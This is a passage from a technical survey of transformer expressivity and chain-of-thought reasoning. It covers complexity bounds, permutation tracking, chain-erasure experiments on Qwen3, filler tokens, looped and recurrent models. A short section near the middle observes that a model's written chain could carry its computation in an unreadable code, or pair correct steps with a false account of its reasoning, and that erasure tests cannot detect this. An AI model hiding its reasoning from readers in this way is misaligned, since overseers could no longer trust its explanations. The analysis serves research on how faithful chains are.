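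In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng and colleagues proved that a constant-size transformer can evaluate arithmetic expressions and solve systems of linear equations, both modulo a prime, by writing out the derivation. If TC0 and NC1 differ, no fixed-depth transformer of polynomial size can do either in one pass for inputs of every length. They also covered dynamic programming, which solves a problem by filling in a table of answers to smaller problems. In their experiments, transformers learned to solve such tasks from written-out solutions but failed to learn to answer directly. As Li, Liu and colleagues point out, these proofs use log precision and vectors of bounded size, and cover one specific P-complete problem rather than every problem that polynomial-size circuits can solve.

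### Answers, hints and chains

Li, Liu and colleagues trained transformers on four tasks to test whether training finds such solutions. One of the tasks, modular addition, needs only a fixed depth.

| Task | Input | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|---|
| Addition modulo 2 or 7 | A list of numbers | The sum so far |
| Permutation composition in S5 | Permutations, each written as five digits in brackets | The product so far |
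| Repeated squaring | A prime, a starting number and one token per squaring | The remainder after each squaring |
| Circuit evaluation | Four tokens per gate | The gate's type, the values of its two inputs and its own value |

The experiments used a separate model for each input length and varied the number of layers. All the models had eight attention heads and represented each token as a vector of 512 numbers. Each model trained for up to a million steps, with 64 newly generated examples per step, so it couldn't succeed by memorising a fixed training set.

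There were three training conditions. In the *base* condition, the model learned only from the final answer. In the *hint* condition, it received dense supervision, as in the single-pass experiments, so it couldn't read its partial results back. In the *chain* condition, it wrote the partial results as tokens after the input and could read them back.

The hint models always did better than the base models. On permutation composition, repeated squaring and circuit evaluation, the chain models did better than both, and the advantage was largest for models with few layers. On S5, only the chain models did well. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing a digit from 1 to 5. (This figure refers to single digits, not to whole permutations.)

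The chain models beat the hint models, although both receive the partial results as labels. The difference must therefore come from reading the earlier results back. Comparing chains with final answers alone wouldn't show this, because a model trained on written steps receives many more labels and might do better for that reason alone.

Reading results back removes the need for more layers, but it also makes each step easier to learn, and the comparison doesn't separate these effects. The second effect can give chain models an advantage over hint models even when a task doesn't need extra depth. Shallow hint models solved addition modulo 7 at moderate lengths, as expected for a task that one pass can express, but chain models still did much better, especially on long inputs.

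The 20% accuracy on S5 isn't a general limit for single-pass models either. The best 12-layer model trained by Liu, Ash and colleagues did far better, but it received each permutation as one token, and its inputs contained only eight different permutations. In the experiment by Li, Liu and colleagues, each permutation takes up seven tokens, including the brackets, and can be any of the 120.

Li, Liu and colleagues scored the chain models with an unusual test. They supplied the correct earlier steps and checked whether the model predicted every token of the chain correctly, instead of having it generate its own chain, which would have taken much longer. With the earlier steps supplied, checking only the final answer would have tested only the last step.

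This test is strict even though the model sees correct steps, because a single wrong token counts as failure. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99.9% of tokens right would score only about 90% on a chain of 100 tokens. A model that predicts every token correctly from the correct preceding tokens would also produce the whole chain on its own by picking the most likely token each time. The score is a lower bound on final-answer accuracy, since a model can make a mistake in its chain and still end with the right answer.

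### Learning one step and repeating it

*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) proves that gradient descent can train a transformer to solve an NC1-complete problem step by step. Earlier proofs of this kind covered only tasks inside TC0, such as parity. The proof is for a one-layer transformer without positional encodings.

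The input consists of clauses such as "x₁ = g₁(x₀)" and "x₂ = g₂(x₁)", followed by a starting value for x₀. In the cup puzzle, x₀, x₁ and x₂ would be the successive positions of one cup, and g₁ and g₂ would be permutations. The model writes the value of x₁, then x₂, and so on. For each new value, attention must find the clause that uses the latest variable, then fetch that clause's permutation and the variable's value. The feed-forward network then applies the permutation to the value.

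The two parts learn in separate stages. The feed-forward network first learns from one-step problems, which contain only the two clauses it needs. Attention then learns from two-step problems, where it has to choose between clauses. In these stages, the model reads the correct earlier values instead of its own predictions.

The feed-forward network does the same calculation however long the list is, but longer lists contain more irrelevant clauses that can draw attention away from the relevant one. How much they do so depends on the type of state. If the state is a number on a clock and each action moves the hand by a fixed amount, only one action leads from 2 to 5. Attending to the wrong clause therefore usually gives a wrong answer, and training corrects the attention. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove that attention becomes concentrated enough for a model trained on one and two steps to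 solve problems whose length is a fixed power of the vocabulary size.

When the task is to track one of five cups, 24 of the 120 permutations move a cup from position 1 to position 3, so about a fifth of the irrelevant clauses lead to the right answer by coincidence. Training doesn't penalise the model for attending to those clauses. A small share of attention stays on irrelevant clauses and adds up on longer lists. For this task, the proof guarantees only that the model can handle twice its training length.

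Repeated self-training extends this limit. A model trained on two-step problems can solve four-step problems. It then trains on its own solutions to those problems, after which it can solve eight-step problems. Eight such rounds are enough to reach 1,024 steps. In principle, the process can continue until the variable names run out, because each name may appear only once in a problem. The experiments matched both predictions. Models trained on a cyclic group with six elements stayed accurate at much greater lengths than models trained on S5, but self-training closed the gap.

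If the state is the whole row of cups, exactly one permutation leads from any row to any other, so there are no misleading clauses even though S5 is non-solvable. Solvability therefore doesn't explain the difference between the two cases. Tracking one cup may be a harder test of length generalization than tracking all five.

The proof relies on strong simplifications. It covers very large vocabularies, fixes most of the attention parameters at zero, and gives the model each clause already divided into variables, actions and values. It therefore shows that gradient descent can learn the steps of the chain in a favourable setting, but not how an ordinary transformer will train.

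### Erasing the steps after the model has written them

In a September 2026 preprint, He and colleagues tested whether trained models use the steps they write. They let a model write its chain, replaced the chain with text independent of it (filler, random tokens or a fixed template), and then asked for the answer.

After such a replacement, the forward passes that produced the original chain no longer affect the answer. Only a constant number of passes remain, and a constant-depth circuit can simulate them. The model's accuracy therefore can't exceed the task's ceiling, which is 1 in 60 for long random lists from A5 if TC0 and NC1 differ.

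He and colleagues trained transformers with 2, 4 and 8 layers and vectors of 512 numbers on the groups A5, S5, Z60 and A4 × Z5, with one token per group element. The chain models wrote the running product after every element. On A5, these models reached 100% accuracy at every length up to 128. When the researchers erased the chains, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%, close to the 1.67% expected from guessing.

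They also trained models with dense supervision to answer without a chain. The results on A5 depended on the number of layers.

| Layers | Accuracy of the final answer | Length up to which the running product stays reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Collapses at 16 elements | About 8 |
| 4 | Collapses at 64 elements | About 30 |
| 8 | Still 88.6% at 64 elements | About 110 |

The last column gives the furthest position up to which accuracy stayed at 90% or higher. He and colleagues interpret it as the largest number of sequential steps that fit into one pass. But a model with eight layers that tracks 110 elements can't be applying them one per layer, so it must combine several at once. The figures therefore measure how far the models' shortcuts reach. This distance grows with depth, as it did in the earlier experiments on A5.

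Models trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards results instead of giving correct outputs to copy, still needed the written steps. He et al. first trained four-layer models on written steps for lists of 32 elements from A5, but stopped before the models had mastered the task. They then continued with one of three common reinforcement-learning methods, GRPO, RLOO or PPO, and rewarded only correct final answers. Models that were already perfect would have learned nothing from this second stage, because every attempt would have received the same reward. After it, the models were right 71% to 80% of the time with written steps and 1.4% to 1.9% of the time without them.

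He and colleagues also prove that no constant-depth procedure can write chains like those of a successful model. If one could, its chains could replace the model's own and still lead to the right answers, so the whole computation would fit within constant depth. For a model that is always right on A5, the procedure's chains would have to differ almost completely from the model's. The tokens of a successful chain must therefore build on one another over a number of rounds that grows with the input. A single pass over the completed chain is then enough to extract the answer.

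### Failures that depth does not explain

On A5, the results match the theoretical ceiling closely, but several other results show that a model can fail well below it. He and colleagues trained four-layer models to write different fractions of the n running products, such as every second one (n/2 steps) or every fourth (n/4 steps). Only the models that wrote all n products succeeded, and the rest stayed at the guessing rate for lists of 16 to 128 elements.

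He and colleagues take this as evidence that a chain helps only when its length grows with the input. But n/2 also grows with the input, and theory doesn't rule out success with a chain of that length. They conjecture that the minimum is about n/log n, which is about 18 steps for 128 elements if one ignores constant factors, while the unsuccessful models wrote up to 64 steps.

The missing labels are a more likely cause of this failure than limited depth. A model that writes every second product has to multiply the previous product by only two new elements in each pass. Four layers are enough for that, since the four-layer models without a chain managed about 30 elements in a pass when they had a label for every product. Missing labels make learning harder because the product of three random elements of A5 is independent of any two of them, so a model that has learned to use two of the three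 still does no better than guessing. Learning k-parity from final answers is difficult for a similar reason.

Models trained only on final answers failed more broadly, staying at the guessing rate on all four groups, even for lists of just eight numbers from Z60, which a model can solve by adding. Models trained with dense supervision and no chain solved Z60 at that length, so He and colleagues don't count the answer-only results as evidence for or against their theorems.

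With dense supervision, the models without a chain of thought were right 25% of the time on lists of 64 and 128 elements from the solvable group A4 × Z5, although the ceiling is 100%. They had learned the first round of counting almost perfectly and then guessed among the four remaining candidates. This supports the explanation that models can learn one round of counting in training but have trouble learning a second that depends on it.

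On S5 with dense supervision, five of eight runs learned the sign of the product at length 64, all eight did at length 128, and none of three did at length 256. Models trained on final answers never learned the sign at lengths from 16 to 64, even after 120,000 steps. A model trained to predict only the sign also failed to learn it.

The result at length 256 probably reflects a limited training budget, because models also did worse at that length on commutative groups. The runs used at most 16,000 steps of 256 lists, about 4 million in total. Li, Liu and colleagues allowed 64 million examples per model.

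Parity shows most clearly that a large drop in accuracy after a model's chain is erased doesn't mean the task needs a chain. Models trained with chains reached 100% accuracy on strings of up to 256 bits, but fell to about 50% when He and colleagues erased their chains, because they had never learned to answer in one pass. Dense supervision was enough for models to learn to count without a chain, and 15 of the 18 trained this way solved parity almost perfectly.

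### Larger models without their chains

He and colleagues found the same problem in Qwen3, a family of publicly downloadable language models trained to write long chains before answering. They presented the group problems as a series of rotations of an object with 60 possible orientations. The prompt listed the result of each rotation from every orientation, so the model could look up each new orientation. They tested 200 problems for each group and length, and allowed chains of up to 2,048 tokens.

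The table gives the accuracy of the largest model (32 billion parameters). In each cell, the first figure is with the full chain and the second is with filler of the same length.

| Group | 4 rotations | 6 rotations | 8 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A5 | 62% / 1% | 37% / 2% | 29% / 1% | 4% / 2% |
| Z60 | 60% / 1% | 32% / 2% | 14% / 1% | 1% / 1% |
| A4 × Z5 | 65% / 3% | 45% / 3% | 24% / 1% | 4% / 3% |

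With filler, none of the four models they tested scored above 4% on any of the three groups. He and colleagues had expected erasure to barely reduce accuracy on the two solvable groups, because the theoretical upper limit on accuracy after erasure is 100% there. They acknowledge that this expectation was wrong, and that their theorems give only an upper limit. The models seem to solve all three groups by going through the rotations one at a time, without using the available shortcuts.

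A tree needs only two rounds to combine four rotations, so the failure on A5 is not evidence of a depth limit in these models. A simple counting task gave a similar result. At the largest size tested, the 32-billion-parameter model counted marked items correctly in 97% of texts, but in only 17% after erasure.

Limited depth also cannot explain why accuracy with the full chain falls as the list gets longer. He and colleagues link the decline on A5 to their theorem about chains of bounded length, but accuracy falls just as steeply on the solvable groups. At 16 rotations, the budget still allows 128 tokens per rotation, and one lookup should need far fewer. More likely explanations are mistakes in the lookups or chains too wordy to finish within the token limit.

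He and colleagues also erased chains on mathematics problems, where the ceiling is unknown. They used MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, a harder American competition. They tested the largest Qwen3 model and three smaller models trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Each model had to give its answer immediately after the edited chain.

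On MATH-500, filler reduced the four models' accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Qwen3 lost 82 points on AIME 2024 and 69 on AIME 2025. Further reinforcement learning didn't change the pattern. He and colleagues evaluated 19 Qwen3 checkpoints trained with correct or random rewards. Accuracy on MATH-500 was 56% to 95% with the chain and 16% to 35% after it was erased. They excluded three other checkpoints that gave the same answers whatever the chain contained.

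He and colleagues interpret the remaining accuracy as the share of problems that a model solves without serial computation. This is a reasonable description of the models, but it doesn't establish which problems require serial computation. The same kind of model failed on groups that a constant-depth circuit can handle, so some of the mathematics problems it failed to solve may also be solvable in a single pass.

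Keeping part of the chain instead of erasing all of it shows when the answer becomes available. The table gives the results for Qwen3 on AIME 2024.

| Part of the chain kept | Accuracy | Cases in which that part already contains the answer |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| First 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| First 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

Accuracy rises almost in step with how often the written steps contain the answer. The model therefore seems to do little of the missing computation in its final pass, and mostly copies an answer it has already written.

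### What erasure reveals about the written steps

Erasing a model's chain can show that the model uses the chain's content. A drop in accuracy means that this model needed something in the chain, though another model might not. If accuracy stays high, the model can answer without it. The conclusion is stronger for long lists from A5, because under the conjecture no transformer of fixed depth can solve them without the chain. A model that does solve them must therefore do the serial part of the computation in the written steps.

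On the mathematics problems, shuffling the sentences in the chain changed accuracy by at most 4.5 percentage points, while shuffling its individual tokens was as harmful as erasing it. He and colleagues attribute the harm from shuffling tokens to the serial work of putting them back in order. Their theory also allows a simpler explanation, that the models can't read chains in such an unfamiliar form.

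They demonstrate this possibility with two hand-built models for A5. Both write exactly the same chain, which contains all the running products and then repeats the answer many times. One model picks the most frequent element, so it still answers perfectly after the chain is shuffled. The other first checks that the chain is in its usual order and gives a fixed answer if it isn't, so shuffling lowers its accuracy to the guessing rate. The shuffled chain contains the answer in both cases, so the second model's drop in accuracy comes entirely from how it reads the chain.

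A chain can carry the computation without being readable. Suppose a model replaces each running product with the name of a different permutation, using a fixed code for all 60 elements of A5. It could decode each name in the next step and still reach the right answer, and erasing the chain would reduce the model to guessing. A person who took the names literally would see a series of wrong products. He and colleagues state that their theorems do not require the chain to be readable or faithful.

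Erasure can't detect dishonest explanations either, because it removes the whole chain at once. A chain could contain the correct running products along with a false account of how the model found them. Erasing it would lower accuracy because the products would be gone, whether or not the account was true.

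## How many intermediate tokens are needed, and what can replace them?

A model that writes the running product after each of 1,000 permutations needs 1,000 extra forward passes, one after another. The task and the way the model's attention works determine whether a shorter chain, or something that takes less compute than text, would be enough.

### What each length of chain allows

In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal asked which problems a transformer with a fixed number of layers and log precision can solve when the number of intermediate tokens grows logarithmically, linearly or polynomially with the input length n.

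| Intermediate tokens | What the model can solve | Extra assumption |
|---|---|---|
| About log n | Nothing outside L (Li, Liu and colleagues lowered this limit to TC0) | None |
| About n | Every problem that an automaton can solve, including the cup puzzle, but nothing that needs more than about n cells of memory | Projected pre-norm |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Generalised pre-norm |

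The assumptions in the last column concern layer normalization. A standard transformer normalizes the whole vector before each attention or feed-forward step. The modified versions can normalize chosen parts of it separately, which helps attention find an exact position. To simulate an automaton, the model writes the state after each input symbol, so when it writes state 501 it has to look up symbol 501. The modified normalization turns each position number into a vector that best matches the vector for the same number.

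For the last row, each token records one step of a sequential machine: its new internal state, the symbol it writes and the direction in which it moves. The model adds up the moves to find the machine's current memory cell, then looks for the latest token that wrote to that cell. Simulating t steps therefore takes about t tokens. Conversely, an ordinary computer can generate the model's tokens in polynomial time if there are polynomially many, so a model with that token limit can't solve anything outside P.

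A polynomial number of tokens can still be large. *Reasoning by Superposition* (Zhu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) gives n² tokens as the best known result for reachability in a directed graph with n vertices, which is a million tokens for 1,000 vertices.

The hierarchy limits what transformers can compute with chains of a given length, but it doesn't determine the chain length a particular task needs. For example, parity is an automaton problem, yet Chiang and Cholak's two-layer model solves it without a chain.

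### Minimum lengths when each head reads one position

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves minimum chain-of-thought lengths for individual tasks without relying on a conjecture. The proofs cover a simplified transformer in which each attention head reads only the highest-scoring position, as in Hahn's 2020 work on parity. The feed-forward networks may compute any function, but the number of layers and heads must stay fixed as the input grows.

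| Task | The chain must grow at least like | Shortest chain given |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of n bits | n | n (running parities) |
| Middle bit of the product of two n-bit numbers | n | n log n, for the whole product |
| Median of n numbers | n | n (the lower half in order) |
| Reachability in a directed graph | Number of edges × log of the number of vertices | The same (breadth-first search) |

The chain for multiplication uses the Fourier transform. For two 1,024-bit numbers, n log n is about 10,000, while long multiplication takes about a million steps.

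It may seem obvious that parity needs n tokens if every bit matters and a head reads only one position. But every bit also matters for the AND of n bits, and a single head can compute that by looking for a 0. The position a head selects can depend on the entire input, so the proof has to control the selection:

1. Fix some of the input symbols so that they draw the heads' attention away from the rest. Each vector computed from the input then depends on at most c of the symbols that are still free, where c doesn't grow with the input. Most of the input can stay free.
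2. A chain token depends on what H heads read in L layers. Fixing another c · H · L symbols is enough to determine that token.
3. Fixing c · H · L · T symbols therefore determines a chain of T tokens, and with it the answer. If T grows more slowly than n, most of a long input is still free at this point.

With c = 10, four heads and two layers, for example, fixing at most 80,000 further symbols out of a million determines a chain of 1,000 tokens. The remaining free symbols then cannot affect the model's answer. But flipping any one free bit changes the parity, so the chain must grow in proportion to n to compute it correctly.

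For automata, the same method shows that the simplified model needs no chain if the automaton's problem is in AC0, and otherwise needs one that grows at least linearly in n. The cup puzzle is outside AC0, so models of this kind need a chain of at least linear length to solve it, whether or not TC0 and NC1 differ.

Ordinary attention can average over many positions, so these bounds don't apply to it directly. They are more relevant to what models learn, because many heads in trained language models concentrate on a few positions, and solutions to parity that rely on averaging are hard to find in training. The paper leaves open whether some other kind of transformer could learn a much shorter chain for any of the four tasks.

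In training experiments from the same work, transformers learned parity on up to 500 bits when they wrote at least about every third running parity, and failed with sparser chains. On the median task, leaving out every second number made some runs fail. Two-layer models learned to multiply binary numbers of up to 16 digits with the Fourier chain. On random directed graphs with 5 to 35 vertices, models with the full search chain had perfect accuracy, while models without a chain did no better than chance on all but the smallest graphs. As with the sparse chains on A5, the failures with shortened chains may come from missing labels, so they don't establish a minimum length.

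### Can many short chains replace a long one?

A model can write many short chains independently and take a majority vote instead of writing one long chain. *Let Me Think!* (Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off on graph connectivity. Each graph consists of two identical, separate parts. The model gets a starting vertex and two possible targets, exactly one of which is in the same part as the start. Whichever target is correct, the model can prove it by writing out a path from the start to that target.

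A single chain of polynomial length can solve this task, but if TC0 does not contain L, a vote among polynomially many chains of constant length can't reliably do better than random guessing. A constant-depth circuit can run all the chains in parallel and count the votes with one more gate, so voting doesn't take the model outside TC0.

To study longer chains, Mirtaheri and colleagues replace the transformer with a simpler model of search that can only look up the neighbours of vertices already found. Their *bridge graph* is a row of junctions, each joined to the next by a short route and a long one. If there are d pairs of routes, with l steps in each short route and 2l in each long one, the shortest path has d · l steps. But the two routes can't be told apart at a junction, so a forward walk that picks routes at random takes about 1.5 · d · l steps on average.

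If the budget is a fixed fraction below 1.5 · d · l, accuracy approaches 50% exponentially fast as d grows. A budget of 1.4 times the length of the shortest path is therefore too small. A majority vote would then need a number of chains exponential in d, whereas one chain with a budget slightly above 2 · d · l almost always succeeds. The gap arises because a short chain has to guess right at most of the junctions. For example, the probability of choosing the short route at all of 20 junctions is about one in a million.

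This exponential gap is proved for the search model, not for transformers. A forward pass with several layers can follow more than one edge, so a real model may need fewer steps.

Mirtaheri and colleagues also trained four-layer transformers on bridge graphs with short routes of 3 steps, long routes of 5 and dead ends of 3. They compared three kinds of chain, using the same number of training tokens for each. The table gives the results for the largest graphs, with a depth of 5. A chain counts as valid if it starts at the given vertex, ends at a target and follows an edge at every step.

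| Chain in the training data | Valid chains | Chance that a random search produces such a chain |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 0.0% | 0.13% |
| A path found by depth-first search | 11.2% | 4.2% |
| The whole depth-first search, including wrong turns | 100% | |

The first junction has three exits, and each later one has four unused exits. A random search therefore finds the shortest path with probability 1 in 3 × 4⁴, or 1 in 768, and it would take about 530 chains to have an even chance that at least one is valid. On smaller graphs, the success rate of repeated sampling closely matched probabilities calculated this way. The models trained on short chains had apparently learned to follow edges but not to identify the shorter route.

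After four rounds of training on its own valid chains for graphs of depth 3, the model first trained on paths increased its share of valid chains from 21% to 92%, and its chains became longer. Some of its early valid chains had included backtracking, which was absent from the original training data, and the later rounds reinforced it.

Three existing models with 32 billion parameters (Qwen3, s1 and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1) showed a similar threshold on a small bridge graph. They needed about 1,000 tokens to do noticeably better than guessing, partly because they began by describing their approach. Majority voting improved accuracy above that length but hardly helped below it.

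### Filler tokens add width

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Jacob Pfau, William Merrill and Samuel Bowman, 2024) shows that on some tasks, a transformer can write a row of dots instead of a meaningful chain and use the extra positions for hidden computation. One such task is to decide whether a list contains three entries that add up to zero. Small transformers learned to solve it with dots after the question, on inputs where they failed when answering immediately. The model can use the dot positions to check different combinations at the same time. However, the models learned to use the dots only with dense supervision tailored to the task.

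Filler tokens such as dots don't add depth, because they are fixed in advance and the model can process them all in one forward pass. A fixed-depth model with polynomially many dots stays inside TC0, as it does with the padding for path doubling.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) shows that this limit is also reachable. The paper studies transformers with a fixed number of layers, whose heads average equally over all positions tied for the highest score. With polynomially many padding tokens, these transformers can solve every problem in TC0 whose circuits a simple procedure can describe. Padding can therefore make up for a lack of width but not depth.

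The kind of attention also matters. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* proves that if each head reads only one position, no polynomial number of dots is enough for parity. An exponential number is enough, but so are just n informative tokens. In the paper's experiment, dots helped trained transformers much less than running parities did, even when dots far outnumbered input bits.

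### Looped layers add depth without text

A looped transformer sends its vectors through the same block of layers several times before it answers. This adds depth without adding parameters or converting intermediate results into words. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2024) proves that a single layer can compose n elements of any finite group if it runs log₂ n times, rounded up. Each loop combines neighbouring stretches of the list, as in the tree for the cup puzzle.

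The layer is small, and constant precision is enough. For 1,024 elements of A5, it needs 10 loops, two attention heads, vectors of 51 numbers and a feed-forward network with 3,636 hidden units, 3,600 of which correspond to the entries in the group's multiplication table.

A looped model can also imitate a chain of thought of m tokens by adding m blank positions and running m loops. Each loop updates only the next blank position, using the result of the previous loop. This saves no sequential steps. A logarithmic number of loops can replace a linear chain only if the task has a fast parallel method, as permutation composition does.

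Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) show that transformers with polynomial padding and a number of loops that grows as a fixed power of log n can solve exactly the problems in NC, the class of highly parallelizable problems. If circuit evaluation is inherently sequential, as most theorists believe, it needs either many more loops or a long chain of thought.

Saunshi and colleagues compared looped models with ordinary ones on other tasks. All the figures are percentages of correct answers.

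| Task | One layer, used once | One layer, looped | Separate layers, same depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 three-digit numbers | 0.0 | 99.6 (12 loops) | 100.0 |
| 32 successive lookups in a string of 256 letters | 49.0 | 99.5 (6 loops) | 99.6 |
| Networks of sums and products modulo 7 | 24.5 | 73.2 (8 loops) | 73.2 |

Reusing one layer barely reduced accuracy, so these tasks seem to need repeated processing more than many different layers. Sanford and colleagues found path doubling on the same lookup task. Saunshi and colleagues' construction for 32 lookups uses seven loops, one more than the trained model. The addition result doesn't show that the task requires depth that grows with n, because adding n numbers is in TC0.

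### Continuous thoughts can hold a set of vertices

When a model writes a token, it commits to one symbol. In a method called Coconut, the model instead feeds its final vector back as the next input. Zhu and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can use these vectors, called *continuous thoughts*, to solve reachability in a directed graph. The number of thoughts only has to exceed the graph's diameter D, here the largest distance from any vertex to another it can reach.

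The vector stores a set of vertices by adding up their embeddings. Suppose edges lead from 1 to 2 and 3, from 2 to 4, and from 3 to 5.

| Thought | Vertices stored in the vector |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 |
| 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| 2 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

For each edge, the first layer gathers the two endpoints in one place. In the second layer, the current thought vector attends to all edges that start at a vertex it stores and adds the vertices at their other ends. A feed-forward network then removes weak signals and gives the remaining vertices equal weight. At the end, the model checks which of two candidate targets the vector contains.

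A written search has to list the branches one after another, whereas each continuous thought follows all of them at once. To do this, the construction gives every vertex its own direction, so the vectors' dimension must grow in proportion to the number of vertices. The search also advances only one edge per thought, so a path of 1,000 vertices would take about 1,000 thoughts, compared with 10 rounds of path doubling.

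Zhu and colleagues tested continuous thoughts on ProsQA reachability questions that need three or four steps, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. A two-layer model was almost perfect with continuous thoughts but scored about 75% with either a written chain or no chain. A 12-layer model with a written chain reached 83%. In the trained two-layer model, the continuous thoughts were more similar to the embeddings of reachable vertices than to those of unreachable ones, and most similar to those of vertices on the search frontier.

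The comparison probably understates what written chains can do, because the training solutions contained only the correct path and gave the model no examples of exploring a branch and turning back. On bridge graphs, models trained on correct paths also did badly, but models trained on the whole search performed perfectly.

### Recurrent layers that can swap

State-space models and other linear recurrent networks stay inside TC0 if their update matrices are diagonal, and some of these models fail even on parity. They fail if every diagonal entry lies between 0 and 1, because multiplying by such an entry can shrink a number but can't flip its sign. Allowing entries of −1 lets the model compute parity by flipping the sign at every 1 in the string.

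*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (2024), by Riccardo Grazzi and colleagues, extends this idea to permutations. It considers matrices of the form I − βvvᵀ, where I is the identity matrix, v is a vector of length 1 and β is a number the model chooses at each token. DeltaNet, a linear recurrent network, uses updates of this kind, normally with β between 0 and 1. For two cups, let v = (1, −1)/√2. If β is 1, the matrix replaces both values with their average, and the model can no longer tell which cup was where. If β is 2, the matrix is

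( 0 1 )
( 1 0 )

which swaps the two values exactly. One such update per token is therefore enough for the cup puzzle. An arbitrary permutation of five objects takes at most four, and products of such matrices can simulate any automaton.

*Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (Terzić, Menet and colleagues, 2025) compares the main types of transition matrix. In the table, n is the number of tokens and N is the size of the state.

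| Matrix | Solvable automata | Non-solvable automata | Cost grows like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal, real numbers | Not all | No | nN |
| Diagonal, complex numbers | Yes, but may need many layers | No | nN |
| Diagonal plus a few vector products, as in DeltaNet | Yes, but may need many layers | Yes, but may need many layers | n²N |
| Any real matrix | Yes, in one layer | Yes, in one layer | nN³ |
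| One non-zero entry per column | Yes, in one layer | Yes, in one layer | nN |

The last row is PD-SSM, which the paper introduces. Each of its matrices sends every state to exactly one state, as an automaton does, and can also scale or rotate the stored values. The product of two such matrices has the same form. With 60 states, enough for A5, multiplying two of them takes 60 multiplications, compared with 216,000 for unrestricted matrices. Combined with transformer layers, PD-SSM also tracked an automaton whose instructions were English sentences of varying length. Transformer layers combined with a diagonal-matrix SSM failed at this task even at the training lengths.

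A computer can multiply these matrices in pairs up a tree, so a layer of this kind has a depth of about log n on a text of length n. That is enough for permutation composition. A fixed number of such layers still has a depth of only about log n, so they can't evaluate arbitrary circuits if circuit evaluation is inherently sequential.

### How far recurrence carries beyond the training length

A model that has learned to apply one swap could in principle repeat that step for any number of swaps, but trained models only partly manage this. In *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?*, Jung, Jung and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on lists of 2 to 10 swaps of five balls, with one loop per swap and labels only for the final arrangement. The table shows how often the models got the entire arrangement right on longer lists.

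| Model | 11–19 swaps | 20–40 swaps |
|---|---|---|
| One small layer, looped | 90.6% | 4.6% |
| Four wider layers, looped | 99.4% | 35.1% |
| Seven small layers, not looped | 28.1% | 0.0% |
| Twelve wider layers, not looped | 38.1% | 0.0% |

On 40 to 80 swaps, even the best looped models were close to guessing. Input format mattered as much as the loops. These models received each swap as a single token and had no position codes. Adding standard position codes to the small looped model lowered its accuracy on 11 to 19 swaps from 90.6% to 18.0%. When each swap was a sentence of several tokens, the model needed position codes to learn the task, and it then scored 0.3% on the longer lists.

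Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *PAR*, got much further by specifying what each loop should do. They looped the middle eight of the 24 layers in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small pretrained language model. In training, the output after loop k had to match the arrangement after k moves. They also rescaled the vectors after every loop to keep their size from drifting. Trained on at most 32 moves, the model got the whole arrangement right in 95.5% of lists with 512 moves.

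The same pretrained model, trained to write out every arrangement, was perfect at the training lengths but scored 0.8% on 512 moves, the rate expected from guessing among 120 arrangements. It probably failed because it had to find the right move in a much longer prompt at each step.

Rescaling and labels for the intermediate arrangements both helped the model handle longer lists. In a related test with lists of up to 16 moves, the model trained with both worked at 16 times the training length. Accuracy broke down at about twice the training length without rescaling, and at eight times or less with labels only for the final answer. Wang and colleagues also trained a model without intermediate labels, using its own answers to the first k moves as the target for loop k, and it reached 85% accuracy at 16 times the training length.

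These results vary widely between training runs. The 95.5% is an average of six runs with a standard deviation of 11 points. Three runs of a 3-billion-parameter model on the related test averaged 58% at 16 times the training length, although the best run scored 100%. The method also uses one loop per move, like the step-by-step procedure of a recurrent network, so 512 moves take 512 loops. The logarithmic shortcut, which combines moves in a tree, would need nine.

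### When several designs solve the same benchmark

In *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, Li and Merrill (2026) argue that A5 has become less useful for comparing recurrent designs because several linear recurrent networks now solve it almost perfectly. It also tests a narrow kind of state tracking, in which the number of objects is fixed and every instruction rearranges them in a known way. A story or program, however, can introduce new people or variables at any point and change the relations between them. Li and Merrill propose tasks with such growing states as the next test.

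*T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) makes the permutation task harder by putting a random dictionary before each list of permutations from S5. The dictionary assigns a four-letter string to each of the 120 permutations, and the model must output the running product after every step, followed by its string. A recurrent network can track the product but has to fit the whole dictionary into its state. A transformer can look up the string, but with four layers, combining permutations pairwise in a tree covers only 16 of them.

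Their own model is a four-layer transformer that also passes a vector from each token to the next. Trained on lists of up to 32 permutations, it was almost perfect within that range. An LSTM and an ordinary transformer of the same size failed to learn the task, even with more than twice as many training steps. On lists of up to 48 permutations, the new model was less accurate but still got some of the tokens right.

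The objection applies mainly to comparisons between recurrent networks that already have suitable matrices. A5 still distinguishes these networks from diagonal models and, if TC0 and NC1 differ, from transformers of fixed depth. For looped transformers, the length at which accuracy falls is still informative, because models that are all perfect on 10 swaps can differ greatly on 30.

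## Do large language models show the same limits?

Most of the experiments so far used small transformers trained on a single task. Large language models learn from general text, and when one gets the row of cups wrong, too little depth is only one possible cause.

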